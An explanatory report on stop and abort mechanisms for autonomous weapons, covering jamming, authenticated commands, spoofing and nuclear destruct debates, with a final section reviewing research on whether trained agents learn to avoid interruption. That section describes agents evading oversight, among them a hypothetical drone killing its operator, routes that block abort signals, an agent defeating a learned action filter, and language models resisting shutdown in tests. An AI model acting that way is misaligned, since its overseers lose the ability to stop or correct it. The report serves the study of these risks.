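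An enemy can jam the link between the operator and the munition, and how easily depends on distance, power and the amount of data sent. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 20 kilometres from the munition and a jammer of equal power is two kilometres from it, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the command. But a stop command is only a few bits long, so the transmitter can spread it over a band 10,000 times wider than it needs. A receiver that knows the spreading pattern can recombine the command and suppress the jamming by a factor of roughly 10,000. The jammer then has to come within about 200 metres of the munition to match the command's strength.

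Spreading the stop command across a wider band of frequencies helps a great deal against a distant jammer but less against one mounted on the target. A munition travelling at 50 metres a second is 200 metres from the target four seconds before impact. A jammer that can match the command's strength at that distance would need 100 times the power to match it from two kilometres. Video carries far more data than a stop command, so spreading it in the same way would take up far too much of the radio spectrum. The operator could therefore lose the video but still be able to stop the weapon. Resistant links make loss of contact less common, but a determined enemy can still cause it at the worst moment.

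An enemy who knows that weapons stop when they lose contact can jam continuously to keep an area safe from them. Burak Oktenli considers this objection to stopping in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He replies that giving a weapon full authority on poor evidence does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that planners define a reduced mode before the mission, in which the weapon would lose permission to engage but could still navigate, track a target, relay data or return. Deciding when it should regain that permission after interference is a separate problem.

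The reduced mode makes jamming less useful to the enemy, but still worthwhile. A munition that keeps tracking a convoy can attack it if the link comes back, but the convoy is safe as long as the jamming lasts, and the munition can wait at most half an hour. Jamming also carries risks for the enemy, because a powerful jammer reveals its position to weapons that home on transmissions and can disrupt the enemy's own radios.

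Letting the weapon continue against a target an operator has already selected weakens this premise more. An enemy who starts jamming after the selection gains nothing, because the munition no longer needs the link. Oktenli allows something similar for certain classes of target, if several independent onboard sensors support the identification. But two sensors can make the same mistake, so their agreement is a weaker safeguard than an operator's earlier look at the picture.

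If a munition continues its mission after losing contact, operators can no longer override it remotely, but its built-in limits on area and time still work. Permission to attack that lapses soon after contact is lost can also restrict how long the munition operates alone. Suppose the link fails five minutes into a 30-minute activation. If the munition continues for the remaining time, it can fly another 75 kilometres and select targets the whole way. If its permission lapses after 60 seconds without contact, it can fly only three kilometres in that time.

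The length of the authorisation determines which side of the dilemma is worse. A convoy driving at 60 kilometres an hour takes five minutes to cross the square. With a one-minute authorisation, a convoy that jammed throughout the crossing would be exposed for only the first minute. With a ten-minute authorisation, jamming would not protect the convoy at all, but the operator could not correct a mistake for those ten minutes. No length fully avoids both problems, although the commander can choose a shorter one near a town than over an empty road.

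### A hundred munitions

Suppose a force launches 100 munitions, the enemy jams 40 of them, and 1 munition in 100 has selected a wrong target. If the jammed munitions abort their attacks, the force gives up 40 attacks to prevent an expected 0.4 wrong ones, losing 99 correct attacks for every wrong one it prevents.

That looks like a poor exchange, and for cheap attacks on an isolated column of tanks it may well be. But it depends heavily on the error rate:

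| Share of wrong targets | Expected wrong attacks prevented | Correct attacks given up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 39.96 | 999 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 39.6 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 36 | 9 to 1 |

Shaya's vehicle recognition networks misidentified far more than one image in ten when the scenes were unfamiliar, so the bottom row is plausible. A commander attacking near a hospital might also refuse a 99 to 1 ratio that would be acceptable at sea.

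The average also doesn't show whether errors are likely to happen together. If the munitions make independent mistakes, there is about a 33% chance of at least one wrong attack among the 40. If they share software and meet the same confusing vehicles, there could instead be a 1% chance that all 40 attacks are wrong. Both cases average 0.4 wrong attacks, but the second could destroy a refugee convoy. An override is especially valuable in the second case, because an operator who saw the first mistake could stop the other munitions.

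If supervisors with working links would have stopped only about half of the 0.4 wrong attacks, letting the jammed munitions continue adds roughly 0.2 wrong attacks compared with normal supervision.

Now suppose that before the jamming began, operators had approved targets for 30 of the 40 munitions and had screened out half of the errors. About 1 in 200 of the approved targets would still be wrong. If only those 30 munitions continue, the force gives up ten attacks and should expect 0.15 attacks on wrong targets. This is a much better compromise than either extreme, provided that operators have time to approve targets before they lose contact.

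The example also holds the enemy's behaviour constant. If munitions reliably stop when they lose contact, the enemy has a reason to buy more jammers. If 90 of the 100 are jammed, the ratio is still 99 to 1, but only ten munitions can still attack. Over a long war, the military disadvantage of stopping could grow well beyond the first day's figures.

### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have responded to jamming by having drones carry out more of the attack themselves. Their small attack drones usually depend on a pilot watching a video feed. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or hills and comes close to any jammer protecting the target. If a jammer on a vehicle cut the link at 500 metres, the example munition would lose contact with its operator just as its ten-second dive began.

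The simplest remedy for lost contact is to have the pilot pick the target and the drone finish the attack. The software then has to follow one object for a few seconds, which is much easier than deciding what to attack. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, worked roughly this way, but they attacked military airfields, where aircraft are easy to tell from civilian vehicles. The same behaviour on a public road would carry more risk.

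According to Just Security, the sensors and software on Russia's V2U let it operate where jamming prevents radio control, so its reported ability to select targets does not depend on a radio link.

The shift seems real but incomplete. The Institute for the Study of War found no large-scale use of AI drones in June 2025, and in McAuliffe's account fully autonomous drones still did not dominate in September 2026. Most of the change so far appears to be towards drones that keep attacking an already chosen target after losing contact, with a smaller and less certain shift towards drones that select targets without contact.

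Jamming has also pushed both armies in the opposite direction, towards drones that unreel an optical fibre behind them as they fly. A jammer cannot block the fibre, so the pilot still sees the drone's video and can break off the attack until the last moment. The fibre can snag or snap, and its length limits the drone's range. A fibre would not suit the example munition, which may fly 90 kilometres back and forth over the same square, but it lets an army attack a nearby vehicle that scouts have already found without giving up the override.

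## Enemies who target the stop mechanism

A hill can cut the example munition's data link, but enemy soldiers also learn from what the munition does next. If they see munitions break off their attacks, they will try to work out why, and once they know, they can make it happen again.

If a sensor fault makes 1 munition in 1,000 abandon a valid attack, an army that launches 1,000 loses about one attack. If the munitions also break off whenever their cameras show people near the target, an enemy who notices this can keep people beside every vehicle, and the army may lose nearly all 1,000 attacks. The laws of war forbid using civilians as shields, but this rule, which is meant to protect civilians, gives an unscrupulous enemy a reason to endanger them.

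An intelligent enemy also invalidates the reliability calculation for duplicate channels. That calculation assumes that the channels' failures are unrelated, but an enemy can attack both at once.

The American directive partly accounts for this. The Department of Defense wants confidence that a weapon will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its developers come to expect countermeasures so different that the original approval no longer covers it.

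Keeping the stop rule secret helps only for a while, because munitions crash and enemy engineers take them apart. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U about eight months after Russia deployed the type. Designers therefore do better to assume the enemy knows how the mechanism works and to keep only a key secret, a long random number they can change.

### False stops, blocked stops and false limits

| Enemy's aim | Effect on the example munition | Main defence | Cost of the defence |
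|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a false stop | It abandons a valid target | Authenticated commands | Keys to distribute and protect |
| Block a real stop | It hits the farm lorry although the operator ordered an abort | Repeated commands on a jam-resistant link | Delay |
| Falsify its limits | It attacks outside the square, or stops inside it | Independent navigation sources | Weight, money and usable area |

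An enemy under attack mostly wants to trigger false stops, but it gains from blocking a real one when the munition has picked the wrong target. A strike on a civilian lorry does the enemy's forces no harm and discredits the army that launched the munition, and a strike on that army's own troops helps the enemy even more.

Defending against one of these aims can make another easier to achieve. For example, if a munition stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy cannot use jamming to block a stop but can use it to cause a false one at any time.

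### Proving who sent the command

Authentication lets the munition check that a command comes from its operator. Before launch, the crew load the same secret key into the munition and the control station. To send a stop command, the station combines the command with the key to calculate a string of bits called a tag, then transmits the command and the tag. The munition repeats the calculation and acts only if its own tag matches. An enemy without the key can only guess the tag. Each command also contains a serial number or the time, so that the munition ignores recordings of old commands.

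Distributing the keys takes work. If every munition has the same key, one captured munition could compromise them all, but if each has its own, a unit with 100 munitions must manage 100 keys, and any other unit that might take over needs copies. A second ground station, like the one that recovered the Fire Scout, helps only if it has the right key.

Changing keys can be slow as well. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how new launch codes and associated equipment for American nuclear missiles are physically transported to each base and submarine. A change at a missile base often takes a full day, and some submarines may need days or weeks just to return to port. An army in the field would need to change keys much faster, since it could lose a control station to the enemy at any time.

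The calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second, but the tag makes the message longer and therefore easier to damage. Suppose a command is 32 bits long, its tag is 128 bits long, and interference corrupts 1 bit in 100 at random. The command alone would arrive intact 72% of the time. With the tag, the message is 160 bits long and would arrive intact only 20% of the time, and the munition rejects it if even one bit is wrong.

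Sending the authenticated command ten times raises the chance that at least one copy arrives intact to 89%. But on a 1,000-bit-per-second link, the nine extra copies take about 1.4 seconds, and the operator has only about 0.9 seconds to spare during a 45-degree dive. Error-correcting codes, which add bits that let the receiver repair some damage, would do better than repetition, though they also lengthen the message.

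A designer could have the munition accept stop commands with a short authentication tag or none, but require strict authentication for any command that widens its limits. Fewer stop commands would be lost, which makes some sense near a town, where a false stop is much less harmful than a missed one. But an enemy who can forge the stop command can stop every munition in the area, and an army that discovers this weakness in its own munitions will probably disable the stop mechanism.

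### Captured weapons

Authentication fails if the enemy can read the key from a captured munition. Tamper protection is meant to prevent that, for example with a circuit that erases the key when someone opens the case. The directive requires anti-tamper measures appropriate to the consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties.

A circuit that erases keys can also do so by mistake, perhaps after a hard knock in a lorry. The munition would then reject all its operator's commands, including a genuine stop. It should therefore be unable to arm without a valid key, so that this fault makes it unusable rather than dangerous. Tamper protection also hinders repairs and investigations into why a munition attacked the wrong vehicle.

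None of this helps if someone altered the electronics before delivery, or if the enemy captures a control station that is still switched on. With that station, the enemy can send commands that pass every check until the army changes the keys.

### False positions

Spoofing replaces a navigation signal with a false one. The enemy can use it to make the munition compute a position inside the square when it is really outside, so the geofence never triggers. The reverse error makes the munition stop when it is still well within its limits.

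A second navigation source limits the position error that a false signal can cause. If the second source is accurate to 30 metres and the software rejects any satellite position more than 100 metres from that source's estimate, a false signal can shift the computed position by at most 130 metres without detection. The designer can allow for this error by moving the software's boundary in by 130 metres on every side, which removes about 10% of the square's area.

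Finding a source that stays accurate to 30 metres is difficult. An inertial unit that drifts by one metre a second is off by 1,800 metres after the half-hour. Navigation software normally corrects that drift with satellite positions, but then any false satellite position also throws off the inertial unit, which no longer provides an independent check. A camera that compares the ground with stored pictures is independent of both, but it adds weight and cost and may fail in fog, snow or darkness.

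Some military receivers use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to forge. But these signals again require keys to be distributed, and encryption alone does not stop an enemy from rebroadcasting genuine signals after a short delay.

The software also needs a rule for when its sources disagree about its position. If it always stops, an enemy can cause a false stop just by creating a disagreement. A better rule depends on where the munition might be. If every position consistent with the readings is a kilometre or more inside the fence, the munition can keep flying while it looks for a better fix. If any of those positions is outside the fence, it should not attack.

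### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

The fear that an enemy might steal a stop command has shaped American nuclear policy for decades. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear forces, refused to fit operational missiles with the destruct charges used on test flights. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes him, citing Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*.

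Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-developed case for such a mechanism in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He was worried about missiles launched by malfunction or without authority. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its own nuclear weapons involved in such an incident. In the years that followed, the United States did not produce a device that could do this in flight.

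Frankel proposed that sensors and early-warning satellites report every launch to a control centre. The people with authority to order a launch would decide whether the reported launch was legitimate. If it was not, they would send a destruct code by satellite, and the warhead would blow itself up in space. He estimated that the satellite transmitter would need no more than 12 watts. Disarming the warhead would be simpler and cheaper, but the country in its path would still see it coming and might retaliate. The warhead's destruction therefore had to be visible to the other side.

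Much of Frankel's paper deals with how to keep an enemy from using the system:

- **Guessing.** The destruct code would be a random 32-bit number, one of about four billion. If the missile accepted only 100 tries, an enemy's chance of hitting on the right one would be about 1 in 43 million.
- **Interception.** The code itself would change periodically. Each new code would travel to the control centre encrypted with another random number that both ends already held.
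- **Theft.** Separate sites would hold the codes for different groups of missiles, so that a spy at one site could not disarm the whole force. A single code could also be split between several sites.

Because tries are limited, an enemy who cannot guess the code might still block the real command by using up the tries with wrong guesses. Frankel's suggestion to keep the reception times and frequencies secret, and to change them, would make this harder.

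Splitting a code involves a trade-off between preventing theft and keeping the code available. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing its part to a spy and a 5% chance of being out of contact when the code is needed, and that the sites fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that an enemy gets the code | Chance that its owner cannot send it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code at one site | 1 in 100 | 5% |
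| Any two of three parts | about 1 in 3,400 | 0.7% |
| All three of three parts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14% |

Requiring any two of the three parts protects against theft better than a single site does, and also makes the owner more likely to be able to stop an accidental launch. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft but leaves the owner unable to stop an accidental launch about one time in seven.

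Frankel accepted that no scheme could eliminate the risk of espionage, so he proposed a second secret command, the "disable code", which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided to launch, making a stolen destruct code useless. This is a clever solution because it keeps the stop available for an accident in peacetime, when it is most valuable, and removes it when a false stop would be most damaging. However, it depends on the disable code reaching the missiles in the middle of a nuclear war.

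In February 1990, the Air Force and the Navy still argued that destruct devices would help an adversary neutralise an American strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that a country trying to build a missile shield in space could surely build a secure link to its own missiles. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were uncomfortable with destruct devices, mainly because these would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. They disliked coded locks even more, because a lock can prevent a captain from firing at all.

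A destruct command might also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel calculated that leaders who had fired in response to a reported attack would gain about 20 more minutes to find out whether it was real. They could then reverse a mistaken launch, but a president who believed that missiles could be called off might fire them sooner, or as a bluff. Frankel thought the record of the previous 40 years made bluffing unlikely.

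Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, argue that cryptography has since removed the main objection. The military could load the codes immediately before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design would still not have the key. Their case is convincing on forged and guessed commands but weaker on insiders and sabotaged parts, and they acknowledge that the scheme presumes nobody has tampered with the electronics. A missile without a receiver has one less part for an enemy to attack. Sabotage is also a realistic worry. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes how American officials have considered cyberattacks on other countries' missiles.

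Official studies have not publicly settled the matter. A committee under the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick examined destruct devices for the Pentagon in 1992, but most of its findings remain classified. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says little is known about the committee's recommendations on these devices. The Navy did put coded locks on its ballistic missile submarines by 1996 or 1997.

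The research organisation RAND later included destruct devices among ten options for reducing nuclear risks. Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, listed a system for destroying missiles in mid-course as a step for the following five to seven years, but that step was not taken. Nunn, by then co-chair of NTI, returned to the idea with his fellow co-chair, Ernest Moniz. In *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, they asked the Biden administration to re-examine it. According to NTI, a new review of nuclear safeguards ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. In September of that year, Allen and Levin wrote that the United States still could not recall or disable a missile in flight.

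The military case against a stop command is weaker for a loitering munition than for a nuclear missile. A stolen code that disarmed a nuclear force could invite an attack on the whole country, whereas one that disarmed 100 munitions would prevent some attacks. But the munition's code is far more exposed to theft, because missiles stay in guarded silos or submarines, while munitions go to front-line units and sometimes land intact on enemy ground. The munition's operator also has only seconds to act, which is too little time to collect parts of a code from three sites.

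### When permission comes back

A weapon that correctly stops itself may start again too soon. In an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli mainly proposes that a weapon's permission to engage should shrink immediately when the evidence supporting it weakens, but return only slowly.

Suppose the example munition may attack only while its navigation and target data score at least 70 out of 100 for quality. Smoke or interference makes the score hover around 70. Under a simple rule, permission depends on the latest reading. Under a slow-recovery rule, the munition loses permission on the first bad reading and regains it after five good ones in a row.

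| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 74 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 73 | 66 | 72 | 74 | 75 | 73 | 76 | 77 |
| Simple rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow recovery | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The simple rule changes the munition's permission six times in twelve seconds, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". The munition could begin a dive in the third second because of a single good reading. An enemy who understood the rule could also control when the munition may attack by interfering with the signal and then letting it recover. Slow recovery is a form of hysteresis, which engineers use in thermostats. A heater that turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not keep switching on and off around 20.

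Waiting protects against a flickering signal but not a steady false one, since an enemy who can fake a position for one second may be able to fake it for five. Oktenli therefore suggests that recovery could also require independent corroboration or new operator input, depending on the mission. For example, a camera fix that agrees with the satellite position is better evidence than four more seconds of the same satellite signal.

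Oktenli also wants each permission to lapse when the evidence for it changes. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military truck, the truck disappears under a bridge, and a farm lorry comes out at the other end. If the software attaches the old approval to the new vehicle, the munition will attack the lorry under an approval that appears valid. Under Oktenli's rule, the break in the track would cancel the approval.

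As with lost contact, one objection is that the enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies in part that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so it can still do other useful work.

Slow recovery, however, makes the sanctuary easier for the enemy to maintain. If permission returns after ten seconds without interference, the enemy can suspend it indefinitely by transmitting for one second in every ten. Oktenli himself points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. A longer wait would reduce the enemy's effort further. The solution is to let strong independent evidence shorten the wait, but if the jamming has also cut off the operator, that evidence has to come from the munition's own sensors, which can make the same mistake.

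The Modern War Institute essay is an argument and reports no trials. Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for all weapons. A ship's gun facing a salvo of missiles may need its permission restored within a second or two. A munition over a town can wait much longer, and if its 30 minutes run out before permission is restored, the army loses one attack.

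## Whether trained software can learn to avoid being stopped

In 2023 a US Air Force officer described a simulated test, which had never taken place, in which a drone killed its operator because the operator kept calling off its attacks. Researchers had been studying the problem it illustrates for years. Software trained with a reward for completing attacks loses some reward each time an attack is aborted, so training may favour any behaviour that makes aborts rarer.

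### The 2023 drone story

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. In the Society's summary, which the software developer Willison (2023) quotes, the drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator whose refusals were stopping it. In Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton adds that the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

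On 2 June the Society added a correction, in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves.

The story also has a gap in its logic. If the drone needs a "go" for each attack, killing the operator or cutting the link leaves it without permission to attack anything, so it earns no more points. The story works only if the drone attacks unless it receives a "no-go" and the simulation lets it fire at the operator without asking. Requiring consent for each target therefore removes the reward that a veto system leaves for cutting the link. But software that earns points through approvals could learn to present targets in whatever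 way gets the most approvals.

### How an interruption becomes a loss

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for such software, explains that if being shut down means a total reward of zero and continuing would earn a positive reward, the software scores higher by preventing the shutdown.

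Suppose the example munition's software earns 10 points for each completed attack and none for an aborted one, and simulated operators abort 30% of attacks. The software then averages 7 points per attack, and any behaviour that reduces aborts will raise its score. Training can find such a behaviour by trial and error, even if the software has no concept of an operator and no wish to survive. This can happen only if the simulation includes aborts and allows some action that makes them rarer.

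Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two ways software could learn to avoid being stopped. It could steer towards situations where people interfere less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling the off switch in advance. A munition might fly behind a hill that blocks its data link. The software could also choose actions that do not trigger the interruption, such as an approach that a monitor fails to flag. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment of this second kind by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

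### Learning that ignores interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for ways to train software so that it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners still want the boxes brought in.

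"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour. A learner is safely interruptible if its uninterrupted behaviour still converges to what would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any replacement behaviour. The chance that a stop command works has to rise towards 100% during training, but it may have to start lower, because an agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. Making some stop commands fail on purpose is acceptable in a simulation but not on a live munition.

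Whether a learner meets the definition can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next state and *γ* (gamma) is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whereas Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, even if a person forced it.

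Now let the munition's software choose between two routes. In the open, an attack earns 10 points and operators abort 30% of attacks. Behind the hill, the detour reduces the reward to eight, but no abort command gets through. Leaving out the discount, the methods value the routes as follows:

| | Open route | Route behind the hill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Open route |
| Sarsa | 7 | 8 | Behind the hill |

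Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also gave a simple fix for Sarsa, which is to update with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, and a munition over a real town meets neither condition.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference to whether a method learns about the behaviour it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa) or about some other behaviour ("off-policy", like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation is wrong, because one version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions when learning. The difference depends on whether the update uses the action the agent chose or the one that people substituted. Methods that try out whole behaviours and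 keep the highest-scoring ones, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to avoid interruptions because they use only the total score.

Langlois and Everitt point out that a learner that ignores interruptions also fails to detect and avoid damage to itself, because a broken actuator changes its actions in the same way as an override. It also learns nothing from the reason for an abort. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function. If the munition's reward function counts a farm lorry as a military truck, the software will accept each abort and keep proposing to attack the lorry.

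### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley (2016), took the opposite approach and treated the human's decision to stop the machine as useful information. In the paper, a robot tries to maximise value for the human but is unsure how valuable an action is. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero.

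Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average. A perfect supervisor would allow every good action and stop every bad one, so deferring to the supervisor yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch, and the gain of 0.5 is the value of the supervisor's information.

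Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by waiting for a fully rational human's decision than by acting on its own, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This may not hold if the human makes mistakes. If an action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, acting without the supervisor has an expected value of 8.5. Deferring to a supervisor who stops every bad action but also wrongly stops a tenth of good ones has an expected value of only 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot does better by bypassing the supervisor. The two options are equal when the supervisor wrongly stops about one good action in 18.

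The result also depends on how bad a bad action is:

| Value of a bad action | Act at once | Defer to a perfect supervisor | Defer to one who wrongly stops a tenth of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 8.5 | 9 | 8.1 |
| −50 | 4 | 9 | 8.1 |
| −500 | −41 | 9 | 8.1 |

Deferring to the fallible supervisor is better again once a bad action has a value below −9. A weapon's incentive to defer therefore looks stronger than the first row suggests, if its designers give a wrongful attack a large enough negative value. However, the table assumes that the fallible supervisor catches every bad action. If the supervisor caught only half of them, and a bad action had a value of −5, the robot would do better alone once the supervisor wrongly stopped more than about 3% of good actions.

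A robot that is certain an action is worth taking has nothing to learn from its supervisor, so waiting for approval gains nothing even if the supervisor is perfect, and loses value if the supervisor makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Badly trained software in a munition can be equally certain that it should attack a farm lorry, but its operator, unlike the toddler, is able to judge whether it should be stopped.

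### What the game assumes

The game has one round, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

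| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which yields an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

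A munition's operator is often in this human's position, watching compressed video while the software also has thermal images. But the calculation includes only the outcome of each action. A commander may want the operator to keep the decision even if average results are somewhat worse, because only a person can be held responsible for a strike.

The off-switch game makes a more basic assumption, that the machine is already trying to serve the human. It therefore does not describe software that earns points for hits. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building a machine that tries to serve the human is a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally treat their goal as settled, though it acknowledges rival views, including that training which rewards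 deference could make deference stable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The 8.1 in the example shows that uncertainty is not enough.

Other recent proposals build deference in directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate objectives, including one for keeping the off switch working, so that deference does not depend on uncertainty about the task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer periods of operation. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents can perform much worse. In his example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five, but it extends the game only half the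 time, no matter how many coins the extra steps offer. A munition with this training might end its search early for no good reason.

Thorstad also doubts the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown. One assumes that an agent's training is no guide to its behaviour in new situations, which he considers implausible for modern systems. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent with some respect for human preferences would take that evidence into account. This argument applies better to general-purpose models than to a munition whose software has learned only to find and hit vehicles. Some language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, although clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the behaviour.

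### What current weapon software learns

Most software in today's autonomous weapons does not learn in a way that would teach it to avoid being stopped. The Harpy compares radar signals with a stored library. Networks that recognise vehicles learn from labelled images, and their training rewards correct labels rather than completed attacks. Such a network can badly misidentify a lorry, but its training does not connect its output with whether an operator later intervenes.

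Software that flies fighter aircraft comes much closer. The agents that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights in 2023 had learned from "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early versions had beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that those versions had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. They train over millions of simulated flight hours, and the training scores their actions against defined objectives, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026).

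Agents trained in simulation could in principle learn to avoid interruption. Whether they would depends on what the simulation includes, so they wouldn't learn about supervisors from a simulated dogfight that doesn't have one.

Developers could also produce the same result by hand. Suppose a team tests 20 search patterns for the example munition and keeps the one that completes the most attacks. If aborts count as failures, the team may choose a pattern that keeps the munition low behind hills, where abort commands do not reach it. This is the same kind of selection as an evolution strategy, and it can happen even if the munition's software does not learn. It seems a more likely way to produce a munition that operators cannot stop than the one in Hamilton's story.

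Leaving aborted flights out of the count does not solve this, because a pattern that led to many bad attacks would look good once the operators' aborts had removed its worst flights from the record. Orseau and Armstrong likewise warn that deleting interrupted episodes from training can introduce bias. A better score would count a justified abort as a success for the whole system and penalize time spent out of contact.

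### Keeping the stop outside the learned software

Engineers usually put the stop where the learned software cannot change it, using a separate backup controller and independent stop hardware. The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in flight because of its high risk and a "lack of independent control", according to Edwards Air Force Base. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced flights of other converted F-16s, in which a pilot switches between human and AI control and the aircraft's core software stays unchanged.

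This answer works against the most direct form of the problem, because learned software with no connection to the abort receiver or the fuze's safety unit cannot learn to switch them off. But the software still controls where the munition flies, which can affect whether a stop order arrives in time. A low route can block the link, and in a dive steeper than about 76 degrees the example munition could not pull up after an operator's order. The separate monitor therefore also has to limit the dive angle and the time out of contact. If the monitor is a trained network, the software may learn to get past it, as Saunders and colleagues' agent did.

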